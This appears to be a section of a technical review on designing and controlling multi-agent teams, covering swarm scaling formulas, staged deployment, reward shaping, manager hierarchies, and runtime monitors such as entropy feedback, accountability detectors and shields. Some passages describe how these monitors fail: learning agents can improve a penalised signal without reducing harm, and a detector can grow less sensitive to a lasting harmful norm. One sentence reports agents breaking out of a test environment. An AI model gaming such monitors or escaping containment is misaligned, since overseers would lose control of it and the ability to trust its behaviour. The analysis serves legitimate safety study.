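In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) fit formulas to the results of millions of simulations. Their vehicles follow programmed rules rather than learned policies. In one task, underwater vehicles search an area, and some are lost along the way. The formula combines the number of vehicles N with their speed V, sensing range R, rate of loss λ and search area A into an effective swarm size:

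N(effective) = (V × R) / (λ × A) × (N − 1)

For example, if each vehicle travels 10 kilometres on average before it is lost and senses objects 10 metres away, and the team must search one square kilometre, the effective size is 0.1 × (N − 1). Clark and colleagues found that vehicles that share their data cover nearly the whole area once the effective size reaches about 1, which here takes 11 vehicles. Without sharing, the formula uses N instead of N − 1, and full coverage requires an effective size of more than 10, which here takes over 100 vehicles.

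The simulations used only 4 to 20 vehicles, with 10,000 runs per setting. The formula extrapolates to 100 vehicles by treating a large swarm as equivalent to a small one with better sensors or fewer losses. This would fail if the number of vehicles mattered in itself, for instance because they got in one another's way or overloaded a radio channel. The simulation could not reveal a communication bottleneck because its vehicles shared data instantly.

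In a second task, 24, 32 or 48 vehicles chased scattering targets. Clark and colleagues found that the pursuing swarm's effective size grew as the 1.5th power of its actual size. The data deviated from the fitted relation by about 14 per cent, but this figure doesn't show how well the relation predicts new sizes, because it was calculated from the same data used for the fit. The largest swarm was only twice the size of the smallest. If the true exponent were 1.4 rather than 1.5, a prediction for 480 vehicles based on the results for 48 would be 26 per cent too high.

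The third task was a battle between two swarms of up to 400 defenders and 100 attackers. If D is the number of defenders and E the effective number of attackers, the fitted curve for the share of attackers that survive simplifies to

1 / (1 + (D/E)²)

Clark and colleagues conclude that the defenders win when D is about twice E, but their curve still shows 20 per cent of attackers surviving at that point. Reducing this to 1 per cent would require D to be about ten times E. The simulated results may fall to zero faster than the curve, but a planner relying on the curve would get very different values of D depending on how many surviving attackers were acceptable.

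This task also had a threshold. When the defenders' weapon range fell below it, the attackers' effective number rose by a factor of 10 to 100. An engineer who had tested only longer ranges would not have predicted this increase. Clark and colleagues do not claim their formulas are universal, and they did not test them on real vehicles.

### Deploying in stages

Reid and colleagues propose increasing a team's exposure to the real world in four stages:

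1. Simple simulations test how the agents coordinate and make trade-offs.
2. An isolated test environment adds realistic constraints.
3. A small pilot uses the real system, with extra safeguards and human oversight.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for known and unknown failures.

If the results of one stage don't match those of the previous one, the organisation investigates before going further. Reid and colleagues offer this procedure as guidance for organisations that control all their agents, but they did not test the whole procedure on any team.

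Each stage can give misleading results. The second depends on effective isolation, which failed in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. In a pilot, the extra human oversight may prevent coordination problems that would appear once people supervise the team less closely.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and reality. They say the factor should be larger for complex environments. A factor chosen for this purpose may be too small if the real team is also larger than the simulated one. In the example of harmful pairs, a simulated team of 100 agents fails in 0.5 per cent of runs. A safety factor of ten raises the estimate to 5 per cent, but a team of 1,000 agents fails in 39 per cent of runs, so the factor would have to be about 80.

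Growing the team gradually gives more warning. If the organisation doubles the team from 100 agents to 200, 400 and then 800, the share of runs that fail rises from 0.5 per cent to 2, 8 and 27 per cent. Engineers could notice the trend and stop. But if a failure occurs only above 700 agents, they will see no sign of it until the team reaches 800. The organisation therefore has to be able to shrink the team and undo the damage at every stage, even if the earlier stages went well.

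## Designing rewards and structure before a team runs

Before a team runs, its designer can choose each agent's rules, the rewards it learns from, and who directs whom. These choices are local, but the designer wants a result for the whole team, such as fast deliveries without deadlocks. According to Jiang, Ming and colleagues (2024) in *Design of Self-Organizing Systems Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this is hard because local actions affect global behaviour nonlinearly and because chance makes the same design perform differently from run to run. A designer therefore has to simulate each candidate design many times, and can usually try only a few.

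### Searching with a cheap model of the simulator

A surrogate model is a formula that predicts the team's performance from its design, fitted to a limited number of simulated runs. It replaces the whole simulator, unlike Itkin's surrogates, which each replace one agent. In *Designing self-organizing systems using surrogate models* (2024), Ming and colleagues used such models to tune box-pushing robots in Webots, a robot simulator. The robots followed programmed rules, and the design variables were rule adoption rates, or how much the robots use each rule. The team had to be fast, save energy and work reliably.

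To balance these goals, the method uses a compromise decision support problem, which looks for a "good enough" design instead of the best one for any single goal. In general, such a search goes as follows:

1. The designer simulates a set of designs spread over the permitted range.
2. A program fits one surrogate to the results for each goal.
3. The designer gives each goal a target and a weight.
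4. The program searches the surrogates for the design x with the smallest total shortfall, Z(x) = w₁d₁(x) + w₂d₂(x) + …, where wᵢ is a goal's weight and dᵢ is the fraction by which the design misses its target.
5. The designer simulates the chosen design to check the prediction.

For example, suppose the only design choice is x, the share of time robots spend pushing rather than keeping clear of one another. Two surrogate models, invented for this example, predict a delivery time of 100 − 50x seconds and a success rate of 1 − 0.4x². The targets are a delivery time of 60 seconds and a success rate of 95 per cent.

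| Time spent pushing | Delivery time | Success rate | Shortfall, equal weights | Shortfall, reliability counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 82.5 s | 95.1% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 60% | 70 s | 85.6% | 0.266 | 0.464 |
| 80% | 60 s | 74.4% | 0.217 | 0.651 |

With equal weights, the search picks 80 per cent, even though a quarter of deliveries fail at that level. If reliability gets triple weight, it picks about 35 per cent. Both searches use the same surrogates, so the result depends heavily on the weights, which the designer has to choose.

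Ming and colleagues report improvements of 6.9 per cent in time efficiency, 8.4 per cent in energy efficiency and 26.2 per cent in reliability. Because all three improved together, the comparison provides little evidence of how well the method resolves real conflicts between goals.

Jiang and colleagues combined the same search with reinforcement learning. They first train the robots until the group behaves stably, then fit surrogates to data from this stage and search for a design that satisfies several goals. They also tested their method on box-pushing. However, the box-pushing robots that Chen and colleagues trained developed different leaders when only the random seed changed, so a surrogate fitted to one trained team may describe the next one poorly.

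The search needs more simulated designs as the number of design variables grows. A quadratic surrogate with d variables has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients and needs at least that many simulated designs, which is 10 for three variables, 66 for ten and 5,151 for a hundred. Adding robots adds no variables if they all share the same adoption rates, but it does if each robot has its own.

Because results vary by chance, each design needs many runs. Estimating a success rate of about 90 per cent with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 900 runs. Doing this for 66 designs takes 59,400 runs, and each run takes longer with more robots. A smooth surrogate can also miss a sudden change, such as the threshold in weapon range that Clark and colleagues found in their simulated battles.

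The best design may change with team size, so a design tuned on a small team to save computation may not suit a large one. In the stick-pulling task that Lerman and colleagues analysed, for example, the best time for a robot to wait before giving up was longer in larger teams. The designer can make team size one of the surrogate's variables, but the surrogate is then reliable only for sizes within the simulated range.

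### Extra rewards and what they can teach

If a team earns a reward only when the box arrives, robots that explore at random may never earn it. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. In *Reward shaping in multiagent reinforcement learning for self-organizing systems in assembly tasks*, Huang and Jin (2022) studied how shaping affects learning and final performance when agents assemble an L-shaped structure. In *Evaluating the learning and performance characteristics of self-organizing systems*, Ji and Jin (2021) added a reward for rotation in box-pushing and in the assembly of a T-shape, and found that the right weight for this reward depended on the task.

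Extra rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a push earned 50 points and delivery earned 1,000, with a discount factor of 0.97. Suppose a run ended on delivery and a robot pushed at every step. Ignoring the points for progress, the robot would collect about 1,410 discounted points by delivering at step 30 and about 1,530 by delivering at step 50. The bonus for pushing would therefore reward slower delivery, whether or not the robots learned to exploit it.

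Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough score of how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of H steps, the discounted extras add up to

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agents can't change where they started, so the extras lower the return of every policy by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

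*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in runs of limited length, every terminal state needs a potential of zero. With a discount factor of 0.97, a 50-step run that ended in a state with a potential of 100 would earn about 22 extra points.

### The same equilibria, but a different outcome

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to teams. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes all of one agent's returns by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so its best response stays the same. The Nash equilibria therefore stay the same, however many agents receive the extra reward.

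They tested this in a game for two agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe reward of 9 or to a choice in which the agents earn 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. A deliberately bad potential assigned 5 to the starting state, 10 to the choice and 15 to the mismatch. Another set of agents received plain bonuses for entering states, including 10 for the choice and 30 for the mismatch. The table shows the total reward for each outcome, with no discounting and a potential of zero at the end. It omits the bonus for entering the starting state, which is the same for every outcome.

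| Outcome | Original reward | With the bad potential | With plain bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions match | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe option | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Actions don't match | −10 | −15 | 30 |

The bad potential leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, while the plain bonuses make a mismatch the best outcome. Agents with plain bonuses learned to mismatch, and agents with potentials never settled on mismatching.

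But the bad potential still did harm. Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72 of 100 repetitions. A good potential raised this to 100, and the bad one lowered it to zero because every team settled for the safe option. Potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agents different initial estimates of each state's value, so it changes what they explore. A single agent that explores enough eventually recovers from a bad start, but a team can get stuck in a worse equilibrium.

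A larger team would probably depend more on a good potential. If ten agents all had to match, random choices would succeed once in 512 attempts, and the risky option would earn almost −10 on average while the agents were still exploring. Agents without reward shaping would then have little reason to keep trying it.

### Finding a useful potential

A potential can preserve the best policy and still guide the agent poorly. Suppose a step towards the goal raises the potential from 10 to 10.2. With a discount factor of 0.97, the agent receives 0.97 × 10.2 − 10 = −0.106, so it loses reward for making progress. If the designer subtracts 10 from both values, the same step earns 0.97 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.194. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such a shift can speed up learning without changing which states the potential favours. The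 tests used single agents in simple environments such as Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill.

Designers can avoid writing the potential by hand. Devlin and Kudenko's *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* derives it from a plan of the steps the agents must take. Two more recent methods use images. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its potential leaves the team's Nash equilibria unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, and keeps improving the potential during training. The guarantee also covers potentials that change over time.

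Some extensions that seemed safe have failed. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting any extra reward into a potential. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method can change the best policy. Their algorithm, PIES, reduces the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

Shaping mainly provides feedback sooner. It doesn't separate one agent's contribution from the others', as difference rewards do.

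### Managers and subtasks

Structure limits how much the agents have to work out together. Geng and colleagues classify learning methods by whether some agents manage others and whether each agent chooses a subtask before choosing its actions.

| | Agents choose actions directly | Agents first choose a subtask |
|---|---|---|
| **No managers** | QMIX, MADDPG, COMA | RODE, LDSA |
| **Managers direct other agents** | Feudal Multiagent Hierarchies, FCRL | Rare |

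Managers are mainly associated with larger teams, and subtasks with longer tasks. In Feudal Multiagent Hierarchies, for example, a manager sets goals and the workers learn to reach them. The manager starts with a list of predefined goals while the workers gain experience.

A single controller for a hundred robots with five moves each would have about 8 × 10⁶⁹ joint actions to compare. If the designer divides the robots into ten groups of ten, each group has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. A top manager that gives each group one of five goals also has 5¹⁰ combinations to compare. Each group has to find its best joint action for each of the five goals, so the ten groups compare about 488 million joint actions in total. Adding the manager's combinations brings this to about 498 million.

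The size of the groups matters as well.

| Grouping | Combinations of goals for the top manager | Joint actions in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 groups of 20 | 3,125 | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| 10 groups of 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 groups of 5 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 3,125 |

With five moves and five goals, ten groups of ten give the manager and each group the same number of combinations to choose from, about 10 million. More goals would let the manager give more precise instructions, but doubling them to ten would raise its combinations to 10 billion. These figures assume that a group can choose well without knowing what the other groups do.

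Subtasks shorten the decision sequence in a similar way. A robot that chooses among five moves for 50 steps has about 9 × 10³⁴ possible sequences. If it instead chooses one of five subtasks every ten steps, it has 5⁵ = 3,125, although it still must learn to carry out each subtask. No agent needs to direct another, so the team can remain self-organising.

Designers often specify subtasks by hand, which requires knowledge of the task. For example, Tang and colleagues wrote separate sets of subtasks for collecting rubbish and for defending in basketball, where the rubbish-collecting subtasks are of no use. RODE forms roles automatically by grouping similar actions, but Geng and colleagues report that it may fail when every subtask needs the same basic actions, such as movement. LDSA instead learns a list of numbers to represent each subtask, and each agent picks a subtask by comparing these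 lists with a summary of its own history.

MASER chooses each agent's goals from states the agents have already visited, selecting those with high estimated value for both the agent and the team. It then rewards the agent for getting closer to them. These rewards are a form of shaping, so they carry the same risk of teaching the wrong behaviour unless they are potential-based.

A language model can also act as the manager. In SAMA, GPT-3.5 Turbo divides a goal among agents already trained with reinforcement learning to follow written instructions. Geng (2026) reports in *Scaling Up Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Hierarchical Heterogeneous Modular Architectures* that putting a language model above learning agents substantially reduced the number of training samples they needed.

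Few of these systems come close to a hundred agents. Feudal Multiagent Hierarchies organised two agents into separate groups. FCRL, in which a top controller assigns subtasks to pairs of agents, ran into limits beyond six. The calculation for ten groups of ten shows how much structure could save, but these tests don't show whether real teams of that size would learn to use it.

### When a manager fails or the groups are wrong

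Managers can make a team more fragile. Suppose a top manager directs ten group managers, who each direct ten robots, and each of the eleven managers has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a run. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10 per cent. Losing a group manager leaves ten robots without direction, and losing the top manager affects all hundred.

Some designs let agents choose their own managers. In Shao and colleagues' *Self-Organized Group for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agents elect several managers, called conductors, at regular intervals. The other agents communicate only with their conductor, which summarises their messages and sends the result back to the group. If elections can exclude a failed conductor, its group goes without one only until the next election. The method also works without further training when the number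 of agents changes.

A bad grouping can do damage even if every manager works. In a chain of a hundred carts, where each cart shares a crossing with the next, ten groups of neighbouring carts leave only 9 of the 99 crossings shared between groups. If a designer instead assigns the carts to ten equal groups at random, about 90 crossings will be shared between groups on average, and the managers would have to coordinate almost every crossing with one another.

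*Self-organization for coordinating decentralized reinforcement learning* (2010) presents a method that groups agents by measuring how strongly they affect each other. A supervisor in each group coordinates how its members explore during learning, and the agents negotiate new groupings as conditions change. These changing organisations outperformed predefined ones.

### Starting small and adding agents

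Designers can also train a small team first and add agents later. Nguyen and colleagues do this because a small team needs fewer attempts to find a reward. If only one joint action earns a reward, three untrained agents with five moves apiece find it about once in 125 attempts, compared with once in 9.8 million for ten agents. If each of the three learns to choose correctly 90 per cent of the time and seven new agents use the same network, all ten will be right in about 35 per cent of attempts (0.9¹⁰). The larger team then earns rewards often enough to keep learning.

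This requires a network that can handle a changing number of teammates. An attention mechanism does this by weighting each teammate's information and summing the results. The sum has the same length for three teammates as for a hundred, and the weights let the agent focus on the teammates that matter most.

The small team must also learn behaviour that suits the large one. Ji and Jin found that policies transferred better to larger teams than to smaller ones, which favours starting small. They also found that learning was most stable within a certain range of team sizes. A designer could start with too few agents for the important interactions to occur. Two robots, for example, would never learn to deal with a queue of twenty at a narrow gap.

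A large team may not need a hand-built structure. *Learning to attend and reorder* (2026) presents SAMPO, which uses attention instead. SAMPO outperformed other leading methods in StarCraft battles of different sizes, including some with hundreds of agents, with the same training settings throughout. StarCraft battles are fairly short, so these results are weaker evidence about long tasks, where dividing the work into subtasks may still help.

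## Steering a team while it runs

Once a team is running, conditions can change, and harmful patterns can appear that no simulation showed. Operators can respond with a feedback loop, in which a controller measures a property of the whole team, compares it with a target, changes something local, such as one agent's rules or rewards, and measures again. This is hard because the controller measures a pattern that many agents produce together but can act only on individual agents. Giusti (2023), in *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the difficulty of linking these two scales as one reason engineers still lack a general design method.

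| Method | What the controller measures | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based feedback | How disordered the team is | Settings in the agents' rules |
| Density and pattern control | How the agents are spread over an area | Each agent's movement |
| Adaptive accountability | Signs that agents are breaking a norm | The rewards, policies or links of the agents most responsible |
| Shields | The current state and the actions the agents are about to take | Any action that would break a safety rule |

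A shield acts before an unsafe action takes effect. The other methods respond to a pattern that has already begun.

### Entropy as a measure of order

Entropy measures, in bits, how evenly a team is spread over a set of options. If pᵢ is the share of agents with option i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

*Learning NEAT Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2023) uses entropy to train simulated robots to cover an area. For a swarm of 20 robots, it divides the floor into 16 squares and calculates the entropy from the share of robots in each square.

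| Where the 20 robots are | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All on one square | 0 bits |
| Five on each of four neighbouring squares | 2 bits |
| Five on each of the four corner squares | 2 bits |
| One or two on every square | 3.92 bits |

Entropy is only a training goal in that study, but a controller could also calculate it while a swarm runs. If entropy fell below a target of 3.5 bits, for example, the controller could make every robot keep further from the others.

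Kalantari, Nazemi and Masoumi built a loop of this kind in *Entropy-based goal-oriented emergence management in self-organizing systems through feedback control loop* (2021). According to Chen and colleagues, the loop adjusts the system's parameters based on entropy measured in real time, and it helped the agents coordinate more efficiently. The agents followed programmed rules in a simulation of the Autonomous NanoTechnology Swarm, a NASA concept for missions that use many small autonomous units. NASA's *ANTS* compares the concept to an insect colony, in which groups of specialists outperform groups of generalists if they coordinate efficiently enough.

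*Guided self-organization through an entropy-based self-advising approach* (Kalantari, Nazemi and Masoumi, 2022), a follow-up on the same simulated mission, added an advisor agent. The advisor uses the entropy of the agents' behaviour to inform them about their situation, which guides them without direct orders. It lowered the adaptation cost at every radio range tested, but sped up adaptation at only some of them. The average entropy of the "ruler" agents fell at 75 per cent of the ranges.

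The lower costs are better evidence of a benefit than the lower entropy. The advisor bases its intervention on entropy, so a fall in entropy mainly shows that the intervention changed the measure it was based on. A swarm could become more orderly without collecting any more data. Measuring entropy also does not guarantee that the feedback loop will reach its target, because that depends on how the agents respond to each adjustment.

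Entropy also contains no information about location. The table gives the same 2 bits for robots crowded together and robots in the four corners, so a controller that receives only the entropy can't determine which way a robot should go.

### Controlling density and pattern

A controller that knows how many robots are in each place can give more precise commands. Suppose 100 robots are in a corridor with four sections, and the target is 25 in each. If the first section has 70 robots and the others have 10 each, 45 have to cross from the first section into the second, 30 from the second into the third, and 15 from the third into the fourth. To avoid overshooting, the controller aims to move a tenth of each number at each step.

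| | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 | Section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots now | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average number to move right | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Each robot's chance of moving right | 6.4% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Average number after the step | 65.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Every section has now closed a tenth of the gap to its target. If the controller repeats the calculation at each step, the gaps shrink to less than a tenth of their original size after 22 steps. Each robot needs only the command for its own section, and the controller still sends only four numbers with 100,000 robots. Chance deviations are relatively smaller in a larger swarm, as in a mean-field model.

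For a continuous area, the controller works with the density ρ, the number of agents per unit of area. If the agents at each point move with velocity u, the density changes according to

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρu)

The right-hand side is the rate at which agents arrive at a point minus the rate at which they leave. If the controller chooses u so that the right-hand side equals k(ρ* − ρ), where ρ* is the target density, the gap between ρ and ρ* shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt). This holds exactly only if the agents can follow the commands and the controller knows the density everywhere. Because it has a central controller, the swarm is not strictly self-organising.

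Giusti's robots form a lattice of triangles or squares without a central controller. Each robot moves according to an interaction law, a rule for reacting to the robots around it, so the signal it uses is local too. Giusti tested the law in simulations and on real robots in the Robotarium, a swarm-robotics laboratory, and also developed a version that automatically adjusts how strongly the robots react.

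The thesis proves local stability for a similar, widely used algorithm, but not for the new law itself. Local stability means a swarm that starts close enough to the pattern will settle into it. It doesn't rule out other outcomes when the swarm starts farther away, such as two patches of lattice that don't line up.

Giusti also measured how microscopic algae and protozoa respond to light. A controller might eventually use light to arrange such organisms, but the thesis contains only a first step, a model of their movement.

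### Tracing a harmful norm to particular agents

Agents in a team can develop harmful patterns of behaviour that nobody programmed, such as hoarding a shared resource. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, calls such a pattern a negative emergent norm when it persists, and proposes a way to trace it to the agents that cause it.

1. Each agent sends a short record of what it observed, did and earned to a shared log.
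2. A detector follows a statistic for each norm, such as how unequal the agents' rewards are or how closely their actions match.
3. If the detector raises an alarm, the system estimates how far each agent was responsible.
4. The system intervenes against the agents with the highest scores.

The detector adds up small deviations over time. If Z is the latest value of the statistic, μ its normal value and δ an allowance for chance, the running total is

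S(new) = max(0, S + Z − μ − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Suppose μ is 0.20, δ is 0.05 and the threshold is 1. If Z rises to 0.35, S grows by 0.10 per step and reaches the threshold in 10 steps. If Z rises only to 0.27, S takes 50 steps. Each alarm raises the threshold and each quiet step lowers it slightly, which keeps the long-run alarm rate near a chosen level. If a harmful norm persists, however, the detector may gradually become less sensitive to it.

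The system assigns responsibility by looking for chains of events that lead from an agent's action to the violation. A chain of length L adds 0.8ᴸ to the agent's total, so more direct influence counts for more. If agent A has chains of length 1 and 2 and agent B has one of length 3, A's total is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 and B's is 0.512. A therefore gets 74 per cent of the responsibility and B gets 26 per cent. The links in a chain come from Granger tests, which check whether one event helps to predict another. One event can help to predict another without causing it, for instance if both have the same cause.

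The mildest intervention subtracts a penalty from a responsible agent's reward for 25 steps. If the agent keeps triggering penalties, the system patches its policy with a small network to block actions that would break the norm. It can also weaken communication links between agents that appear to collude. After three separate alarms within five minutes, it freezes learning and alerts a human operator.

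### The benefit shrank as the team grew

Alqithami tested the method on reinforcement-learning agents in two simple games. In one, agents requested shares of a limited resource, and a share above a set size broke the norm. In the other, they contributed to a common fund. Across 324 settings with 10, 50 or 100 agents, the method lowered the violation rate compared with PPO alone in 96 per cent of settings, with a median reduction of 11.9 per cent. The agents' total reward hardly changed.

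The table shows the reduction in the resource game when none of the agents was deliberately disruptive.

| Agents | Reduction in violations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 6.2% |
| 500 | 1.5% |

Even the smaller teams broke the norm often. With 100 agents, the violation rate fell only from 70.6 to 63.4 per cent. The benefit declines as teams grow, possibly because the system acts on a limited number of top-ranked agents. Patching five agents at a time, for instance, would cover half of a ten-agent team but only 1 per cent of a team of 500.

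In other runs, 5 or 10 per cent of the agents began to misbehave at step 200. The median delay before detection was 71 steps. When 10 per cent were disruptive, the agent with the highest responsibility score was one of them 97 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice. But the 97 per cent figure covers only cases where the system produced a score, and the highest score identifies only one of the ten disruptive agents.

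Alqithami also tested parts of the method separately. Penalties alone left the violation rate in ten-agent teams at 52.0 per cent, the same as with no intervention. Patching alone lowered it to 41.1 per cent, the same as the full method. The benefit therefore came from blocking actions rather than changing incentives.

This matters for the method's guarantee, which is about penalties. Alqithami's theorem puts the long-run violation rate at or below

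η* = αH / (λH − g)

where α is the false-alarm rate, H the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ its size per step, and g the most that disruptive agents can gain per step. The theorem requires only that λH be larger than g, and Alqithami concludes that the violation rate stays strictly below one. But with the values Alqithami uses, α = 0.05 and H = 25, the ceiling is 1.25/(λH − g). If λH exceeds g by 1, the ceiling is 125 per cent, which rules nothing out. To guarantee a rate below 10 per cent, λH would have to exceed g by more than 12.5. The proof also assumes that the agents' policies change less and less over time.

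Larger teams also need more storage for the log. If 100 agents each write one 40-byte record per step, the records fill 4 gigabytes in a million steps, about eight times Alqithami's estimate for the whole log. Storage grows in proportion to the number of agents, so the log is still manageable for much larger teams.

A much simpler rule did better in the same games. It capped every agent's action at the permitted limit, so there were no violations. With 100 agents in the resource game, the total reward was 11 per cent higher than with the accountability method. Alqithami treats this rule as an ideal benchmark. Like a shield, it works only if the designer can state in advance which actions are unacceptable.

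### Shields for a whole team

A shield checks the agents' chosen actions and replaces any that would break a safety rule. Masking also blocks actions, but it usually applies to one agent at a time, whereas a team's shield has to check combinations of actions. For example, either of two robots may enter a narrow gap, but not both at once.

The shield also has to account for future violations, because two fast carts heading for the same crossing may be unable to stop in time even while they are far apart. So before the run, a program works out which joint actions in each state leave the team able to avoid a violation from then on. If the program's model of the environment is correct, the shield keeps every policy safe, even one that is still learning.

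A shield for the whole team quickly becomes too large to compute as robots are added. If each robot can be on any of 100 squares and has five moves, n robots have 500ⁿ combinations of positions and moves.

| Robots | Combinations to check |
|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 125 million |
| 4 | 62.5 billion |
| 10 | About 10²⁷ |

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports this problem in practice. Its program could not build whole-team shields for more than two agents on the grid maps tested. As an alternative, the paper proposes factored shielding, in which several shields each protect part of the map. A robot is under a region's shield only while it is in that region.

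If the 100 squares form four regions of 25, a shield for two robots in one region has to cover 125² = 15,625 combinations, and four such shields cover 62,500 in total. A shield's size depends on how many robots can be in its region together, not on the size of the whole team. But if all ten robots could be in one region at once, its shield would have to cover about 9 × 10²⁰ combinations. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that factored shields save much computation only if very few agents ever interact.

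With factored shields, two agents learning on the grid maps had no collisions, and their policies were about as good as those trained with a whole-team shield. The 2021 paper also tested factored shields on navigation tasks with four agents trained by MADDPG, a team too large for a whole-team shield. The agents' learning still converged. Four agents is still a very small team, so these tests don't show how the method would perform with many more.

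Other researchers have tried to intervene on as few agents as possible. In one design, a greedy algorithm looks for a small group of agents that can keep the team safe by switching to a backup policy, while the rest carry on. This disturbs the team less, but it still needs a central shield, so it doesn't scale. In another design, agents' shields merge only when the agents come close to each other, which reduces communication.

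*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* instead uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield relies on guarantees that other agents' shields enforce. In a line of ten trucks, for example, each truck's shield assumes that the truck in front won't brake harder than a certain limit, and guarantees the same to the truck behind. The designer then needs nine shields for neighbouring pairs and a simple braking limit for the leader, instead of one shield for all ten. But each guarantee depends on the one before it, so if a truck brakes harder than its limit, the guarantee no longer holds for the truck behind.

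### What local shields miss

A local shield can't enforce a limit on the whole team unless the designer divides that limit among the shields. Suppose a warehouse has ten regions and enough power to charge 20 robots at once. If each region's shield lets three robots charge, 30 could charge at once and overload the supply. A limit of two per region prevents this, but then a region with five waiting robots can't use an empty region's unused power. The shields could share a running total instead, but this would require more communication.

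Shields also allow any harm that the safety rule doesn't cover. For example, a rule against collisions permits a deadlock, and a limit on each seller's price would allow sellers to agree on the same high price within that limit. Designers can add rules about progress or agreements, but these are harder to check because they concern a whole sequence of actions by several agents.

### Acting on old information

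Feedback can make a problem worse if it arrives late. Suppose a controller corrects a fraction k of the team's error at each step, but its measurement is d steps old:

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k × e(t − d)

The error shrinks to zero only if k is below 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)). Above that limit, the controller keeps correcting an error it has already removed, and the team swings further each time.

| Delay | Largest safe correction per step |
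|---|---|
| None | 200% of the error |
| 1 step | 100% |
| 10 steps | 15% |
| 71 steps | 2.2% |

Corrections based on a slow signal therefore need to be gentle, which leaves more time for harm. In Alqithami's tests, ten disruptive agents in a team of 100 could have taken 710 harmful actions during the median delay of 71 steps. Later corrections can restore a fair division of a resource, but irreversible harms, such as a collision or a leak of private data, have to be prevented.

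### Small groups inside large averages

A team-wide signal can miss harm by a few agents. The Gini index, one of the statistics in Alqithami's method, runs from 0 if everyone gets the same to nearly 1 if one agent gets everything. If one agent takes ten units of a resource and every other agent takes one, the index is 0.43 in a team of ten, 0.08 in a team of 100 and 0.02 in a team of 500.

Monitoring every agent separately would make a single agent's unusual behaviour easier to spot, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each of 500 detectors has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per hour, the operator gets five false alarms an hour on average. Monitoring agents in groups, by task or location, is a compromise, because one agent's behaviour shows up more clearly in a group of ten than in a team of 500.

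### When the agents respond to the controller

Agents that are still learning treat the controller as part of their environment. If the controller penalises a signal that only roughly tracks the harm, they may learn to improve the signal without reducing the harm. Their behaviour can change so much that the controller's original settings no longer suit them. Alqithami also warns that penalties can make agents so cautious that they stop trying useful new actions.

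Even agents that don't learn can respond in unexpected ways. Scheidler, Merkle and Middendorf (2013), in *Swarm controlled emergence for ant clustering*, added control agents to a swarm whose members gather objects into clusters, as some ants do. Some of the control agents' behaviours strengthened the clustering. This is useful to a designer who wants better clusters, but it also means that an intervention meant to suppress a pattern could reinforce it.

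### How tight the control should be

A controller that removes all variation may also remove the adaptability that makes self-organisation useful. *Robot Swarms in an Uncertain World* describes this trade-off with a normalised entropy index, which is the entropy divided by its maximum. With five possible moves, the maximum is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If 90 per cent of the robots make the same move and the rest are split evenly among the other four, the entropy is 0.67 bits and the index is 0.29. The paper divides the scale into a zone of order, a zone of chaos and a "corridor of quasi-equilibrium", in which a swarm is neither rigid nor random. It applies the index to a single parameter and leaves several parameters to further research.

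The best level of order depends on the task. When all nine agents in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues chose the same server, their choices had zero entropy, yet they finished fewer jobs than random choices would have on average. A controller that rewarded order would not have acted to separate them. Among the box-pushing robots, the lead often passed to a different robot when the box had to turn. A controller that treated every change of leader as a fault might leave the team unable to turn the box.

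Control can be looser where mistakes are easy to reverse. A designer might use a shield to forbid collisions but let the robots choose their own routes and roles. An entropy controller could intervene only when the team's entropy leaves a wide acceptable range.

### Applying these methods to language-model agents

The tests of these four methods described here all used other kinds of agent. The NASA swarm followed programmed rules, Giusti used simulated and real robots, and the accountability and shield tests used reinforcement-learning agents in simple simulations.

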